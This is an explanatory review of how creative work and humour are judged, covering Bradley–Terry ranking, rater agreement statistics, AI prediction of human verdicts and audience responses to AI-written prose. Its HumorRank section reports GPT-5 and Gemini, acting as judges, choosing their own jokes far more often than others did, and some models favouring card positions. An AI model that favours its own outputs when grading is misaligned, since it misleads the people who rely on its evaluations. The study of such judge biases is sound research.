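Asking people which of two jokes is funnier gets round differences in generosity, since a harsh rater and a kind one can both answer. The price is that nobody learns whether either joke is any good. Counting wins is also unfair if some jokes faced weaker opponents than others. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a solution in 1952, which gives each work i a strength sᵢ and assumes that

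P(i beats j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ)

A work of strength 2 beats a work of strength 1 with probability 2/(2 + 1), or 67%, and beats a work of strength 4 with probability 2/(2 + 4), or 33%. Only the ratios matter, so strengths of 20 and 10 would give the same prediction as 2 and 1. An analyst chooses the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Each work then has one number, which can be used to compare works that voters never compared directly, as long as a chain of other comparisons connects them.

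Zhang and colleagues note that developers typically assume the Bradley–Terry model when they train AI systems on human preferences, treating the reward model's score as the logarithm of the strength. Researchers also use Bradley–Terry to rank joke-writing models, as Ajayi and Mitra (2026) do in *HumorGen* with verdicts from an AI judge.

The model works badly when an audience contains groups with different tastes. Suppose 60% of people rank three jokes A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them C, B, A. Then A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each with 60% of the votes. No set of strengths can reproduce all three results. Strengths of 9, 6 and 4 give the correct 60% for A against B and for B against C, but they imply that A beats C 69% of the time. The best compromise predicts 57% for each of the first two pairs and 63% for A against C.

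The ranking matters, even if a few percentage points may not. C comes last, below B, although C is the favourite of 40% of the audience and B is nobody's favourite. A comedian who had time for two jokes and chose them by score would drop C. The votes would also look the same if there were no groups and everyone was undecided, leaning 60 to 40 in each vote.

Preferences can also run in a circle. Suppose a third of the audience rank the jokes A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. The model has to give all three the same strength, so it predicts that the favourite in each pair will get 50% of the votes, when it really gets 67%. The equal scores would make it look as if people don't care which joke they hear, when everyone has a definite order of preference. An analyst has to compare the predicted results with the real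 ones, or look at how individuals voted, to discover either problem.

### Expert panels

The psychologist Teresa Amabile introduced the consensual assessment technique in 1982. She defined a product as creative to the extent that suitable judges independently agree that it is. The judges should know the domain. They work separately, see the works in different random orders, and rate each work relative to the others instead of against an ideal. The researcher gives them no definition of creativity, and reports the average rating for each work and how well the judges agreed.

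This is close to Hume's joint verdict of true judges, except that the main evidence that the judges are good is that they agree. But judges who trained at the same schools may agree because they share a prejudice, and the statistics would look the same if they agreed because of shared insight.

A panel can also work from written criteria. In *Art or Artifice?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (2023) asked eight writers and writing teachers how they would measure creativity in fiction, and condensed the 126 answers into 14 yes-or-no tests. These include whether the ending feels earned and whether the story is free of clichés. Ten other experts then applied the tests to 48 stories, three experts to each story. Twelve of the stories had appeared in *The New Yorker*, and AI models of 2023 had written the others from the same plots.

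A story's score is the number of tests it passes. Different experts' totals for the same story correlated at 0.69, which is strong, although they agreed less about which tests it had passed. Two experts can therefore both give a story nine out of fourteen while admiring different things in it. The choice of stories also made agreement easier, because the *New Yorker* stories passed about 12 tests on average and the weakest model's passed about one. Experts ranking twelve *New Yorker* stories would probably agree less.

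### Prizes, sales and other decisions

Buying a coat costs money, and a gallery that hangs one picture has less room for others. Decisions like these measure uptake directly, and investigators can record them as a count, a sum of money or a yes or no. Raters give up nothing comparable, and their ratings may have little to do with what they would buy.

The reasons behind a decision are much harder to work out. A coat's sales depend on its price, whether the shop put it in the window, and the same kinds of luck and social influence that made the Music Lab's worlds differ. Prizes depend on who is on the jury and give almost no information about the losers. A reader who knows only which caption won the contest can't tell the second-best entry from the worst.

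People are also poor at guessing such outcomes. In a 2014 study by Tan and colleagues, people correctly guessed which of two wordings of a tweet had been retweeted more 61% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

### How much people agree

All these methods combine the verdicts of people who may disagree, so it matters how much they do. The simplest measure is how often two people give the same answer, but this can be misleading. Suppose two critics each pass 80% of stories. They would agree on 68% of them even if they decided at random (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Kappa (κ) corrects for this:

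κ = (actual agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the critics actually agree on 80% of the stories, κ = (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.375. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Krippendorff's alpha (α) equals 1 minus the ratio of actual disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so it is 1 when people agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. An α of 0.16 means that people disagreed only 16% less than if someone had shuffled their ratings among the works. Alpha can also treat the gap between one star and five as worse than the gap between one and two. For numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC), which they interpret in much the same way.

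In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to search for published measurements of human agreement on 1,270 criteria for judging humour, fiction, news and other writing. They found a relevant study for 716 criteria. Agreement was below 0.40 for about half of these and reached 0.80 for only 5%.

Some of the studies involved experts. In *Navigating the Joke Space* (Amir, Ngo and colleagues, 2026), three comedians rated the originality of jokes. *How Consistent Are Black List Evaluations?* (Leonard, 2026) examines scores from a service that evaluates unproduced screenplays. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compares readers trained in creative writing with lay readers. Van der Wal and colleagues (2020) trained coders to mark different kinds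 of humour in television scenes.

| What people judged | Who judged | Agreement | Original study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a tweet was meant to be humorous | About 1,300 volunteers; 27,282 tweets | α = 0.57 | Castro and colleagues |
| How funny a humorous tweet was | The same volunteers | α = 0.16 | Castro and colleagues |
| How funny a short text was | 20 people per text; 10,000 texts | α = 0.12 | Meaney and colleagues |
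| How offensive a short text was | The same people | α = 0.52 | Meaney and colleagues |
| How original a joke was | 3 comedians; 240 jokes | κ = 0.19 | Amir and colleagues |
| Whether a story passed a test of craft | 3 experts per story; 48 stories | κ = 0.27 to 0.66 | Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues |
| Which of two excerpts was better | Readers trained in creative writing | κ = 0.41 to 0.67 | Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon |
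| Which of two excerpts was better | Lay readers | κ = 0.08 to 0.26 | Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon |
| How good a screenplay was | Black List readers | ICC = 0.29 to 0.37 | Leonard |
| Whether a television scene contained parody | 3 trained coders | α = 0.82 | Van der Wal and colleagues |

People agree much more about what kind of thing a work is than about how good it is. Most people could tell that a tweet was meant to be funny, but they agreed little about whether it was funny. Training improved agreement about prose, though the comedians agreed barely more than the general public. Agreement can be low outside the arts too. Spangher and colleagues cite a review of 48 studies in which agreement between referees judging the same scientific manuscript averaged only κ = 0.17.

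Spangher and colleagues summarise agreement in the short-story tests as κ = 0.27 to 0.39, but that range covers only the eight tests with the lowest agreement. The average over all fourteen was 0.41. Many of the other studies measured something only loosely related to the criterion in question. Agreement also depends on the works, not just the people judging them. The humorous tweets in Castro and colleagues' study averaged only 1.35 out of 5 for funniness, so there were few clear differences to agree about.

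The biggest trap is that averaging makes agreement look much higher. Spangher and colleagues cite a study in which 66 people rated how sarcastic some synthetic speech sounded. The ICC was 0.15 for a single listener but 0.92 for the average of all 66. The Spearman–Brown formula connects the two. If one judge's reliability is r, the reliability of an average over k judges is

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

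With r = 0.15 and k = 66, R is 9.9/10.75, or 0.92. The formula also works in reverse, giving a single rater's reliability from a panel's. In a 2008 study of consensual assessment by Kaufman and colleagues, ten poets rated 205 poems with a panel reliability of 0.83, which implies about 0.33 for a single poet. A second panel of ten similar poets would rank the poems much as the first did, even though any two of the poets might often disagree.

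### The agreement ceiling

Disagreement limits how well anyone can predict people's verdicts. Suppose people split 60 to 40 on every pair of jokes. A predictor that always picks the more popular joke will match a randomly chosen person 60% of the time, and no predictor can do better without information about that person. This limit, the agreement ceiling, is the share of people who prefer the more popular joke, averaged over all pairs. If half the pairs split 90 to 10 and the other half 50 to 50, the ceiling is 70%.

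The same predictor matches the majority on every pair, so its developer could truthfully report an accuracy of 60% against individual votes or 100% against the majority's choice. The 60% is better than it sounds, because two random people agree with each other only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). An accuracy figure for taste therefore means little unless it comes with the target used and the highest accuracy possible for that target.

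The caption contest shows how far apart the two targets can be. Zhang and colleagues showed paid online workers one caption from a contest's top ten and one ranked between 1,000 and 1,009. The workers picked the higher-ranked caption only about 61% of the time, much as the AI models of 2024 did. When comparing whole groups of ten captions, a former cartoon editor of the magazine picked the higher-ranked group 94% of the time, while the workers did so less than 60% of the time. So someone with the right experience could predict the crowd's ranking. The workers may also have had different tastes from the people who vote on the magazine's website, which would lower their score even if they reliably picked the captions they found funnier.

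More information about a person raises the ceiling on how accurately their responses can be predicted. In the example of jokes A, B and C, a predictor that is given each listener's group can be right every time. A recommender system with years of a user's history may therefore exceed the ceiling for predicting a stranger.

### Minority tastes

An accuracy of 60% can be spread across people in very different ways. If the minority consists of different people for each pair, the predictor is right about each person 60% of the time. If the minority is always the same 40% of people, the predictor is always wrong about them and always right about everyone else. Majority scoring gives the predictor full marks in both cases. It also counts a joke that 40% of people love and the rest dislike as a failure, just like a joke that nobody likes.

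Meaney, Wilson and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Take it Personally*, looked for differences between groups of raters in their competition. Women rated a joke set outside a gay bar 2.6 on average, and men rated it 1.6. For a joke about blind children, women averaged 1.3 and men 2.0. An average that counted men and women equally would rank the first joke higher and hide men's preference for the second. People aged 56 to 70 were the most likely to say they didn't get a joke, and those aged 26 to 40 gave the highest ratings.

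However, few jokes divided men and women this sharply. Over the whole collection, men gave the higher humour rating in only 53% of comparisons. Age and gender are easy to record but probably explain little of the disagreement about humour. A developer who reports separate scores for men and women could still miss a minority who share only a sense of humour.

One remedy is to predict the whole spread of responses instead of the average. Another is to let a particular community decide the criteria. Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, did this for objects that AI models often depict incorrectly. They worked with blind and partially sighted people in the UK on guide canes and braille notetakers. They also worked with residents of two Indian states, covering a white and gold saree and the snake boat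 used in festival races in Kerala, and a board game and a drum in Tamil Nadu.

In hour-long online workshops, participants explained how pictures should and shouldn't show each object, and the researchers turned their answers into a scoring rubric. They then tested whether an AI model that can process images could apply the rubric to new pictures. Researchers usually ask people only to rate finished pictures. These participants helped set the criteria, so a general audience that had never used a guide cane couldn't outvote them.

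This protects a minority from the majority outside it, but a community can have minorities of its own. Johnson and colleagues accept that members may disagree, and treat the participants as experts on their own experience, not as representatives of everyone who shares their identity. The researchers also chose the communities and the objects, with guidance from team members who belonged to each community. The method probably works better for guide canes than for jokes, because a rubric can include only what people manage to put into words. People who use a cane every day can explain what is wrong with a picture of one, but people who share a sense of humour often can't say what makes a joke funny.

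## How well AI predicts human verdicts

A person can learn from examples which jokes make a friend laugh, even if the friend can't say why, and an AI system might do the same. In tests from 2025 and 2026, AI systems matched people's verdicts on humour and fiction from 13% to more than 80% of the time. Much of that range comes from differences in whose verdict the system had to predict, how many options it chose from, and whether it had learned from the people in question.

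### The funniest of ten cards

Cards Against Humanity is a party game in which players complete the sentence on a black card with a phrase, usually a rude one, from a white card. On the game's website, a player sees one black card and ten white ones and picks the funniest. In *Cards Against LLMs*, Fettach, Bied and colleagues (2026) gave the hands from 4,947 of these rounds to Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Grok 4, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. They ran the tests between January and March 2026, and newer models have since replaced all five. Each model saw every hand twice, with the white cards in a different random order each time.

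The models picked the same card as the player 13% to 18% of the time, with Claude the most accurate. Guessing would give 10%. A simple rule that ignores the black card and picks whichever white card players choose most often in other rounds did better than any of the models, at 19%. However, the rule used 84,110 other rounds from the same website, while the models had no information about its players. The models also had to reply with only a number and the card's text, which left no room for working through the joke.

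Some of the models' choices had little to do with humour. DeepSeek picked the third card in the list far too often, and Grok favoured the last. The order was random, so a card's position couldn't make it funnier. People may also favour certain positions, but the website's data don't record where each card appeared on the player's screen. The models' choices also differed from people's by topic. Cards about bodies and bodily functions made up 31% to 40% of the choices of every model except GPT, compared with 21% of people's choices. All five models picked cards about politics or identity at most about half as often as people did. Fettach and colleagues suggest that safety training may steer models away from such jokes.

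A statistical model fitted to measure how much these habits explained used only the position and topics of each white card, not the black card. It predicted 36% of Grok's choices but only 17% of GPT's. When Grok was shown the same hand in a new order, it made the same choice only 63% of the time.

The AI models also agreed with one another 21% to 45% of the time, more than any of them agreed with people. Fettach and colleagues take this as a sign that the models have partly converged on a sense of humour that people don't share. But only one person played each round, so nobody knows how often two people would pick the same card from the same hand. The conclusion depends heavily on that rate.

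Whether a score of 18% is good depends on how often people choose the same card. Suppose 20% of people would choose the favourite card in each hand, with the rest spread evenly over the other nine. Two people would then agree only 11% of the time (0.2² + 9 × 0.089²). A perfect judge of the crowd's taste would always choose the favourite, so it would match a given player 20% of the time and another perfect judge every time. A score of 18% would therefore be excellent, and accurate models would agree with one another more than with people. If 70% of people would choose the favourite, 18% would be very poor. The success of the simple rule shows only that the highest achievable score is at least 19%.

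The biases are evidence against the more favourable interpretation of the models' results, since a card's position wouldn't affect a perfect judge's choice. Still, the experiment shows only that these models scored lower than a rule with better information about the players, not how far they were from the best possible score. It also found no group of players, by gender, politics or country, whose choices the models matched much better, though with 824 identifiable players it could have missed modest differences.

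### Two captions and a familiar crowd

AI has done much better with *The New Yorker*'s caption contest. In *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models a description of a cartoon and asked them to tell a top-ten caption from one ranked about 1,000th, a task that paid online workers had found hard. Earlier systems were right about 67% of the time, and Zhou and colleagues raised this to 82.4%.

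One problem holding back GPT-4o, a model from 2024, was that it couldn't always tell what was in the cartoon. Of 379 machine-written descriptions, 89 contained errors, including one that described a snake swallowing an animal as a turtle. Correcting the descriptions raised accuracy from 70% to 73%. Adding explanations of the jokes by o1-preview, a 2024 model that reasons before answering, raised it to 76%, whereas adding GPT-4o's own explanations instead lowered it to 71%. Telling GPT-4o to imagine it was a typical *New Yorker* voter barely helped.

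The largest improvement came from training a model on the crowd's rankings in 279 contests, with the other 100 kept for testing. Zhou and colleagues say the result matched human experts, although they also report that the experts were 90% accurate on the same task. They report that training also helped on a harder version, which compared captions ranked 30 to 39 with those ranked 300 to 309.

AI's scores of 82% on captions, with two options, and 18% on cards, with ten, can't be compared directly, so they don't show that it understands captions much better. The Bradley–Terry model offers a rough conversion. It gives a work of strength 2 a 67% chance of beating a rival of strength 1. If the same rule applies to a hand of ten, the stronger work has a 2/(2 + 9), or 18%, chance of beating nine such rivals at once. A predictor that always picked the stronger work would therefore score 67% on captions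 and 18% on cards, even if it judged both equally well.

The targets also differ. A caption's rank combines many people's ratings, so individual quirks largely cancel out, and the two captions were about a thousand places apart. Each card choice was a single decision by a stranger. Training probably matters as well, but its effect may be limited. Fettach and colleagues trained a conventional machine-learning system on the 84,110 rounds, with information about both the black and the white cards, and it reached only 19.8%. Either that system was too simple to learn what makes a combination funny, or one stranger's choice is very hard to predict.

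Accuracy can depend on the type of predictor even when the task and the target stay the same. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced WritingPreferenceBench, which contains pairs of creative texts matched for length and factual accuracy, so that a judge can't succeed by spotting mistakes. Reward models that directly output a score chose the text that people preferred about 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing did so about 82% of the time.

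### How AI judges of humour go wrong

Researchers often use an AI judge to compare joke-writing models because human judges are slow and expensive. In *HumorRank*, Ajayi and Mitra (2026) set out to rank nine models this way and documented the designs that failed.

Llama 3.3 70B, a model from 2024, first scored jokes about news headlines from 0 to 100. It often repeated scores, giving fifteen jokes about whether body wipes work only six different ones. Two rambling jokes of more than 160 words each got 87, while a 90-word joke that imagined experts "weighing in" on a set of scales got 62. When funniness was divided into four parts, each scored from one to five, the scores varied even less. The model gave 88.5% of jokes the same total, and for almost a third of the headlines every joke tied. A scale from 1 to 20 didn't help either, since 83% of the scores fell between 13 and 16.

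Asking the judge to choose between two jokes avoids this problem but creates others. When an early version of the instructions encouraged long reasoning, the judge declared about 62% of the contests ties. Ajayi and Mitra also found that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each chose their own jokes 87.5% of the time, so they rejected both as judges.

That evidence is weaker than it looks, because the test used only five headlines. Each model's jokes appeared in 40 contests, and the model picked its own joke in 35 of them. GPT-5 may also have been right to prefer its own jokes. In the full tournament, with Llama as the judge, it won 84% of its contests on headline jokes, close to the share it had awarded itself. The evidence that Gemini favoured its own jokes unfairly is stronger, because Gemini won only 63% when Llama judged.

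The final design used Llama and Qwen 2.5 72B, another 2024 model, as separate judges. They compared jokes in pairs, with the order swapped to counter position bias, and identified the comic devices and flaws behind each verdict. The two judges chose the same winner in 83% of contests. On each of two collections of prompts, they agreed on which model ranked higher in 34 of the 36 possible pairs.

AI models can agree with one another for bad reasons, as the card game shows, so Ajayi and Mitra also asked three people to judge 90 pairs of jokes. The card study lacks a measure of how well people agree with one another. Here, the three people agreed only moderately (α = 0.42). Llama agreed with each of them about as well (0.43 to 0.46), and slightly better with Qwen (0.51). For these jokes, Llama seems to have been about as good a guide to one person's taste as another person was. But with 90 pairs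 and three people, the test could have missed a fairly large difference between Llama and a person.

### What written criteria leave out

A developer can improve an AI judge by showing it many examples of what people liked, as Zhou and colleagues did, or by writing down what it should look for. Written criteria are cheaper and easier to inspect, but they work only if people can put what they like into words. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of people's preferences written criteria miss.

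The CreativePreferences dataset contains 2.8 million texts and 317 million human judgements. It covers 42 prediction tasks in humour, fiction, journalism, law, academic research, mathematics and programming. The judgements are decisions that people had made before the study, such as votes for jokes on the online forum Reddit, magazine editors' selections, and *Saturday Night Live*'s choices to broadcast or cut sketches. They therefore measure uptake, which luck and social influence may have affected.

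For each task, the researchers built three predictors. The first uses only checks that a program can carry out, such as counting words. The second adds written criteria, such as whether a joke misdirects its audience, which an AI judge applies to each text. The third, the full model, also reads the text and learns directly from the record of what people preferred. The articulability gap is how much better the full model predicts than the second predictor does. It measures the part of a shared preference that a model can learn from examples but that the written criteria don't capture.

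They measure accuracy by AUC, the chance that a predictor gives a randomly chosen successful text a higher score than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. Guessing gives 0.5, so the share of the predictable preference that written criteria capture is

(AUC with written criteria − 0.5) / (AUC of the full model − 0.5)

One task was to predict votes for stories on r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people write fiction in response to a prompt. The written criteria scored 0.665 and the full model scored 0.792. Measured from a baseline of 0.5, the written criteria achieved 57% of the full model's gain (0.165/0.292).

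Perhaps the researchers simply hadn't thought of the right criteria. To check, they used four automated methods to propose criteria in repeated rounds. They then estimated what was still missing with a technique that ecologists use to count animals: if almost every fish in the net already has a tag, few untagged fish remain in the lake. If the latest round improved the AUC by G, and a fraction μ of its proposals were new, the undiscovered criteria should be worth at most about

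G × μ / (1 − μ)

For example, if a round adds 0.004 to the AUC and a fifth of its proposals are new, later rounds together should add no more than 0.001. This assumes that the most valuable criteria turn up first, so one very useful criterion that nobody had thought of could break the rule. For the stories, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, and the estimated limit was 0.668.

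The full model could also have an unfair advantage if it learns clues that have nothing to do with quality, such as which prompts attract more voters. The researchers searched for such clues and corrected for them. For the stories, they estimate that removing every such clue would lower the full model's AUC to about 0.73, which would halve the gap. They also estimate that a gap would remain even with perfectly worded criteria and an ideal AI judge.

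In all seven fields, written criteria missed some of the preference that the full model could predict. The gap was largest in fiction and academic peer review, at 34% to 39% of the predictable preference. On the forum r/Jokes, written criteria captured a surprisingly high share, about 85%. Two of the most useful criteria were how shareable a joke is and whether it misdirects. A simple program can't check either of these, and programs accounted for a smaller part of what written criteria captured in humour than in any other field.

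The 85% is a share of what the full model can predict, not of all votes, many of which may depend on luck or personal taste. If the full model had an AUC of only 0.60, written criteria with an AUC of 0.585 would capture 85% of the predictable preference but still predict the winning joke poorly.

### Why large groups are harder to describe

Written criteria worked best for selections made by experts and worst for popular votes. For fiction, they predicted which stories would appear on curated best-of lists as well as the full model did, but captured only 57% of what it predicted about the crowd's votes. In peer review, they captured 64% of what the full model predicted about prizes, 61% about acceptance and 58% about citations. Across 28 tasks, the criteria tended to fall further short of the full model when more people took part in each decision (ρ = 0.46, where 1 would mean the shortfall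 always rises with the number of people).

Spangher and colleagues explain this with the sociologist Harry Collins's argument that communities have knowledge nobody can fully write down. Their norms keep changing as members respond to one another, and newcomers learn them by taking part. For example, someone who reads a forum every day may know that a certain kind of twist has become tiresome, although this isn't written down anywhere and readers loved such twists last year.

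The evidence doesn't support two more ordinary explanations for the gap. One is that averaging many votes removes individual quirks, which might give the full model a clearer pattern to learn, but the proportion that written criteria missed was unrelated to how predictable a task was. The other is that a large audience might contain groups with opposite tastes, which a single list of criteria would fit badly, but writing separate criteria for different subfields didn't close the gap. These checks don't rule out Collins's explanation, but a moderate correlation across 28 very different tasks is far from proof, and the researchers don't claim to have shown that the gap consists of such knowledge.

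Two people also read texts that scored much higher under the full model than under the written criteria. They often noticed clear writing, a twist, or a new idea. These qualities are easy to name but hard to define well enough for an AI judge to apply. For instance, whether an idea is new depends on what other people have written.

### Can a joke be put into words?

In another experiment by the same group, *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher and colleagues tested how well AI models can convey 1,270 criteria to one another in words. Humour had more criteria that were hard to convey than any other field. One example that models may never manage to convey is "comic voice". This is surprising if written criteria capture most of what is predictable about votes for jokes, because that would suggest humour is fairly easy to describe.

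In the basic test, one model is given a criterion and marks which texts satisfy it. A second model is given some of the marked texts, without the criterion, and writes a rule to explain the marks. If that rule produces the same marks as the criterion on new texts, the second model has recovered the idea.

The researchers also tested whether better models would help by measuring how closely the marks of 14 models of increasing capability agreed with one another. For most criteria, agreement rose with capability or reached a high level. For 65, it levelled off below the standard set by trivial rules, such as whether a text contains a question mark. Of the 278 humour criteria, 41 were among these 65. Many of the 65 depend on knowing a performer or a community, as in-jokes do. GPT-5.6, which is far more capable than any of the 14 models, didn't bring any of the 65 up to the standard.

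This experiment didn't measure laughter or votes, so its results don't contradict the 85%. A predictor can do well on r/Jokes by detecting misdirection even if it can't recognise a comic voice. Voice probably matters less there, because most posts are short jokes that stand alone, whereas a stand-up comedian's persona develops over many performances. If the full model can't recognise comic voice either, that weakness lowers both scores and doesn't appear as a gap between them. Spangher, Huang and colleagues have shown that words capture most of what one model could learn about one forum's votes, so their remark that "jokes truly can be explained in words" goes further than their evidence allows.

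Conversely, AI models can predict quite well how many laughs a text will get, although people hardly agree about how funny short texts are. As with the cards, models can agree with each other on a verdict that people don't share.

The list of resistant criteria is also less certain than the overall pattern. When Spangher and colleagues simulated the effect of measurement error, a resistant criterion kept its classification only 65% of the time on average. Measuring the models' capability in two other ways changed the number of resistant humour criteria from 41 to 3 in one case and 129 in the other. This experiment therefore can't establish that any single criterion is hard to convey, although comic voice may well be.

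### Choosing by written criteria

The articulability gap matters most when a predictor decides which texts an audience will see. Spangher and colleagues first tested this on groups of human-written texts from which a community had already chosen a winner. The full model picked the winner more often than the written criteria did in 13 of 16 tasks. When the two chose different texts and one choice was right, the full model was right about 1.5 times as often as the criteria for stories, and 4.4 times as often for predicting which academic papers would be highly cited.

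For each prompt, they then collected 18 AI responses from three families of models, using instructions that ranged from casual to literary, and added stories that people had written for the same prompt. They ranked the whole collection twice, once with the full model and once with the written criteria. On average, the full model's top-ranked text placed above about 70% of the texts in the ranking by written criteria. The top-ranked text by written criteria placed above only about 60% in the full model's ranking.

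Over 7,236 generated stories, the written criteria rewarded escalation, payoff and dialogue, while the full model gave more weight to rhythm, subtext, ambiguity and voice. For a prompt about a necromancer, for example, the written criteria favoured a dialogue-heavy scene between a master and an apprentice with a strong payoff, and the full model chose a quiet first-person account with no dialogue. Each ranked the other's choice around tenth out of 22.

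The researchers conclude that selecting by written criteria loses preferences that people haven't put into words. The result suggests this, but nobody asked readers which stories they liked. Only the full model measured the loss, and it had learned from people's choices among earlier texts, so it might be wrong about AI-written ones. The difference between 70 and 60 is also partly due to the setup, because the full model uses the scores on the written criteria in addition to whatever else it has learned.

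A story picked at random would come at about the 50th percentile, so choosing by written criteria still improved the result as judged by the full model, though by less than it might have. The test was also mild, because it involved only one choice from about twenty finished stories. Training a model to score well on the same criteria would put them under much more pressure, but the researchers left that experiment for later.

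## How audiences judge work made by AI

Many researchers who ask readers to judge AI-written stories don't reveal that a machine wrote them, because people who dislike AI might mark down a good story. In these blind tests, short AI-written passages and jokes often do as well as work by trained people. Telling people that AI wrote the work often lowers their ratings, and it is debatable whether knowing this distorts their judgement or gives them information they need.

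### Imitating fifty authors

In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) compared 28 writers with three AI models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro). All but one of the writers had a Master of Fine Arts degree in creative writing or were studying for one. The task was to write a passage of 200 to 450 words in the style of one of 50 celebrated authors, such as Marilynne Robinson or Haruki Murakami. Writers and models got the same twenty extracts from the author's work, the same description of the style, and the same summary of what the passage should contain.

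The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o separately for each of 30 living authors, training it further on the author's complete books. They cut the books into passages, had GPT-4o summarise each one, and trained the model to turn the summaries back into the author's prose. They left out the passage that the test was based on.

Judges then compared a human and an AI passage with the same content, without being told which was which. Three of the 28 writers and five of 131 lay readers with college degrees judged each pair. Writers never judged their own work. A majority vote in each group decided the winner.

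| Pairs in which the majority chose the AI passage | Experts | Lay readers |
|---|---|---|
| Better written, prompted models | 17.3% | 56.0% |
| Closer to the author's style, prompted models | 28.0% | 47.3% |
| Better written, fine-tuned model | 62.2% | 68.9% |
| Closer to the author's style, fine-tuned model | 81.1% | 80.0% |

The experts went from preferring human writing in 82.7% of pairs to preferring AI writing in 62%. Chakrabarty and Dhillon say that lay readers preferred AI writing throughout, but chance could explain a preference for it in 56% of 150 pairs.

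*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), a related study, provides better evidence about lay readers. It used the same design with 516 general readers, about twenty of whom judged each pair. They clearly thought the prompted models wrote better than the human writers, but had no preference on style. After fine-tuning, they chose the AI passage as better written 70% of the time, and the experts did so 58% of the time. The article also gives these results as odds ratios of 5.42 and 1.87, which look larger because they are the squares of the ordinary odds (70 to 30 is 2.33 to 1, and 2.33² is about 5.4). The two studies appear to share their expert verdicts, so the 58% doesn't independently confirm the 62%. The 58% is lower because it counts individual votes, while the 62% counts the majority of three votes, which exaggerates a slight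 preference.

The losing passages were by young writers imitating someone else, and Chakrabarty and Dhillon accept that such writers may not be good mimics. The text used for fine-tuning was also, on average, 583 times as long as the instructions. The researchers didn't test the models against the imitated authors' own passages because readers might have recognised them. The results therefore show that a fine-tuned model can beat promising writers at short imitations, but not that it writes better than Robinson or could sustain a novel.

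Experts and lay readers also gave different reasons for their judgements. Lay readers praised passages that flowed well and were easy to follow. One complained that the sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace were "unbearably long", although Wallace is famous for long sentences. Experts wrote more about the narrator's point of view, the imagery and the syntax. One admired the "image-after-image punchiness" of the fine-tuned model's imitation of Robinson.

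Experts seem to have favoured the fine-tuned passages partly because fine-tuning removed habits typical of AI prose. Pangram, a commercial detection program, identified 97% of the prompted passages as AI-written but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Experts tended to reject the prompted passages that Pangram rated most likely to be AI-written, and clichés explained about 16% of this link. General readers showed no such tendency. The experts and Pangram may have been responding to the same bad writing. But the experts may also have guessed that a machine wrote those passages and marked them down for it, in which case hiding the label didn't make the test blind.

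### Writers who revised their criteria

A few weeks later, Chakrabarty interviewed 21 of the writers. Each had received 15 pairs of passages to read beforehand, all of them pairs in which the AI passage had won. In ten, a judge had preferred the AI passage to the writer's own, and in the other five, the writer had preferred the AI passage to another person's.

Many of the writers were shaken. One said of the choices, "you want to always be picking the person." Another admitted looking mainly for readability and worried about having chosen the easier passage over the more unusual one. A third described writing as a way of seeing and thinking that AI eliminates. A fourth said people buy a book expecting "another mind at work on the other side".

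The writer who had looked for readability may already have valued originality but overlooked its absence when quickly comparing two short passages. If so, the writer should also count a lack of originality against a human passage, and should be able to spot it without knowing who wrote each passage.

Other writers may have changed their standard because a machine had met the old one. They praised voice and imagery when they judged the passages, but several emphasised process and intention in the interviews. This is weaker evidence of a change than it seems, because they had no information about the process during the blind test.

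Alternatively, the maker may always have been part of the standard. Readers of a memoir seldom mention that they expect it to be true, but they feel cheated if they learn that the author invented it. The writer who spoke of another mind seems to have had a similar expectation about fiction. On this view, the first verdict was right about the words, but the writer also cared about who wrote them.

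We can't tell from the interviews which explanation is right, and it may differ from writer to writer. Before the writers learned the results, nobody asked them what they valued, and there was no comparison group of writers who learned they had lost to another person. If such writers also began to doubt their criteria, the cause would be losing, not AI. The remark about writing as a way of thinking is a separate point, since it gives people a reason to write that could hold even if the AI passage is better for the reader.

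### Favourite pictures

People associate liking a work with a human having made it, even when nobody tells them who did. In autumn 2024, the blog *Astral Codex Ten* showed its readers 50 pictures, 26 of them AI-generated, and asked which were human-made. The median score was 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. Participants then named their favourite. In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) analysed the answers of 9,152 of the 11,123 participants, excluding those who named no favourite or hadn't judged whether their favourite was human-made.

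People said that their own favourite was human-made 76.6% of the time. Other participants said so of the same pictures only 54.6% of the time. Some people say "human" more often than others, and some pictures look more human to everyone, so the researchers allowed for both with the equation

Hᵢⱼ = βFᵢⱼ + αᵢ + γⱼ + εᵢⱼ

People were an estimated 22.1 percentage points more likely to judge a picture human-made if it was their favourite, after accounting for each person's general tendency to say "human" and each picture's general tendency to look human. For example, if a person's habits and a picture's appearance would predict a 55% chance of the answer "human", the chance would be about 77% if the picture was that person's favourite.

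The link was positive for all 50 pictures and about as strong for AI-generated favourites (21.8 points) as for human-made ones (22.4). So people liking human work and correctly recognising it can't fully explain the link. Familiarity with famous paintings doesn't explain it either, because the link was just as strong among people who had seen none of the pictures before.

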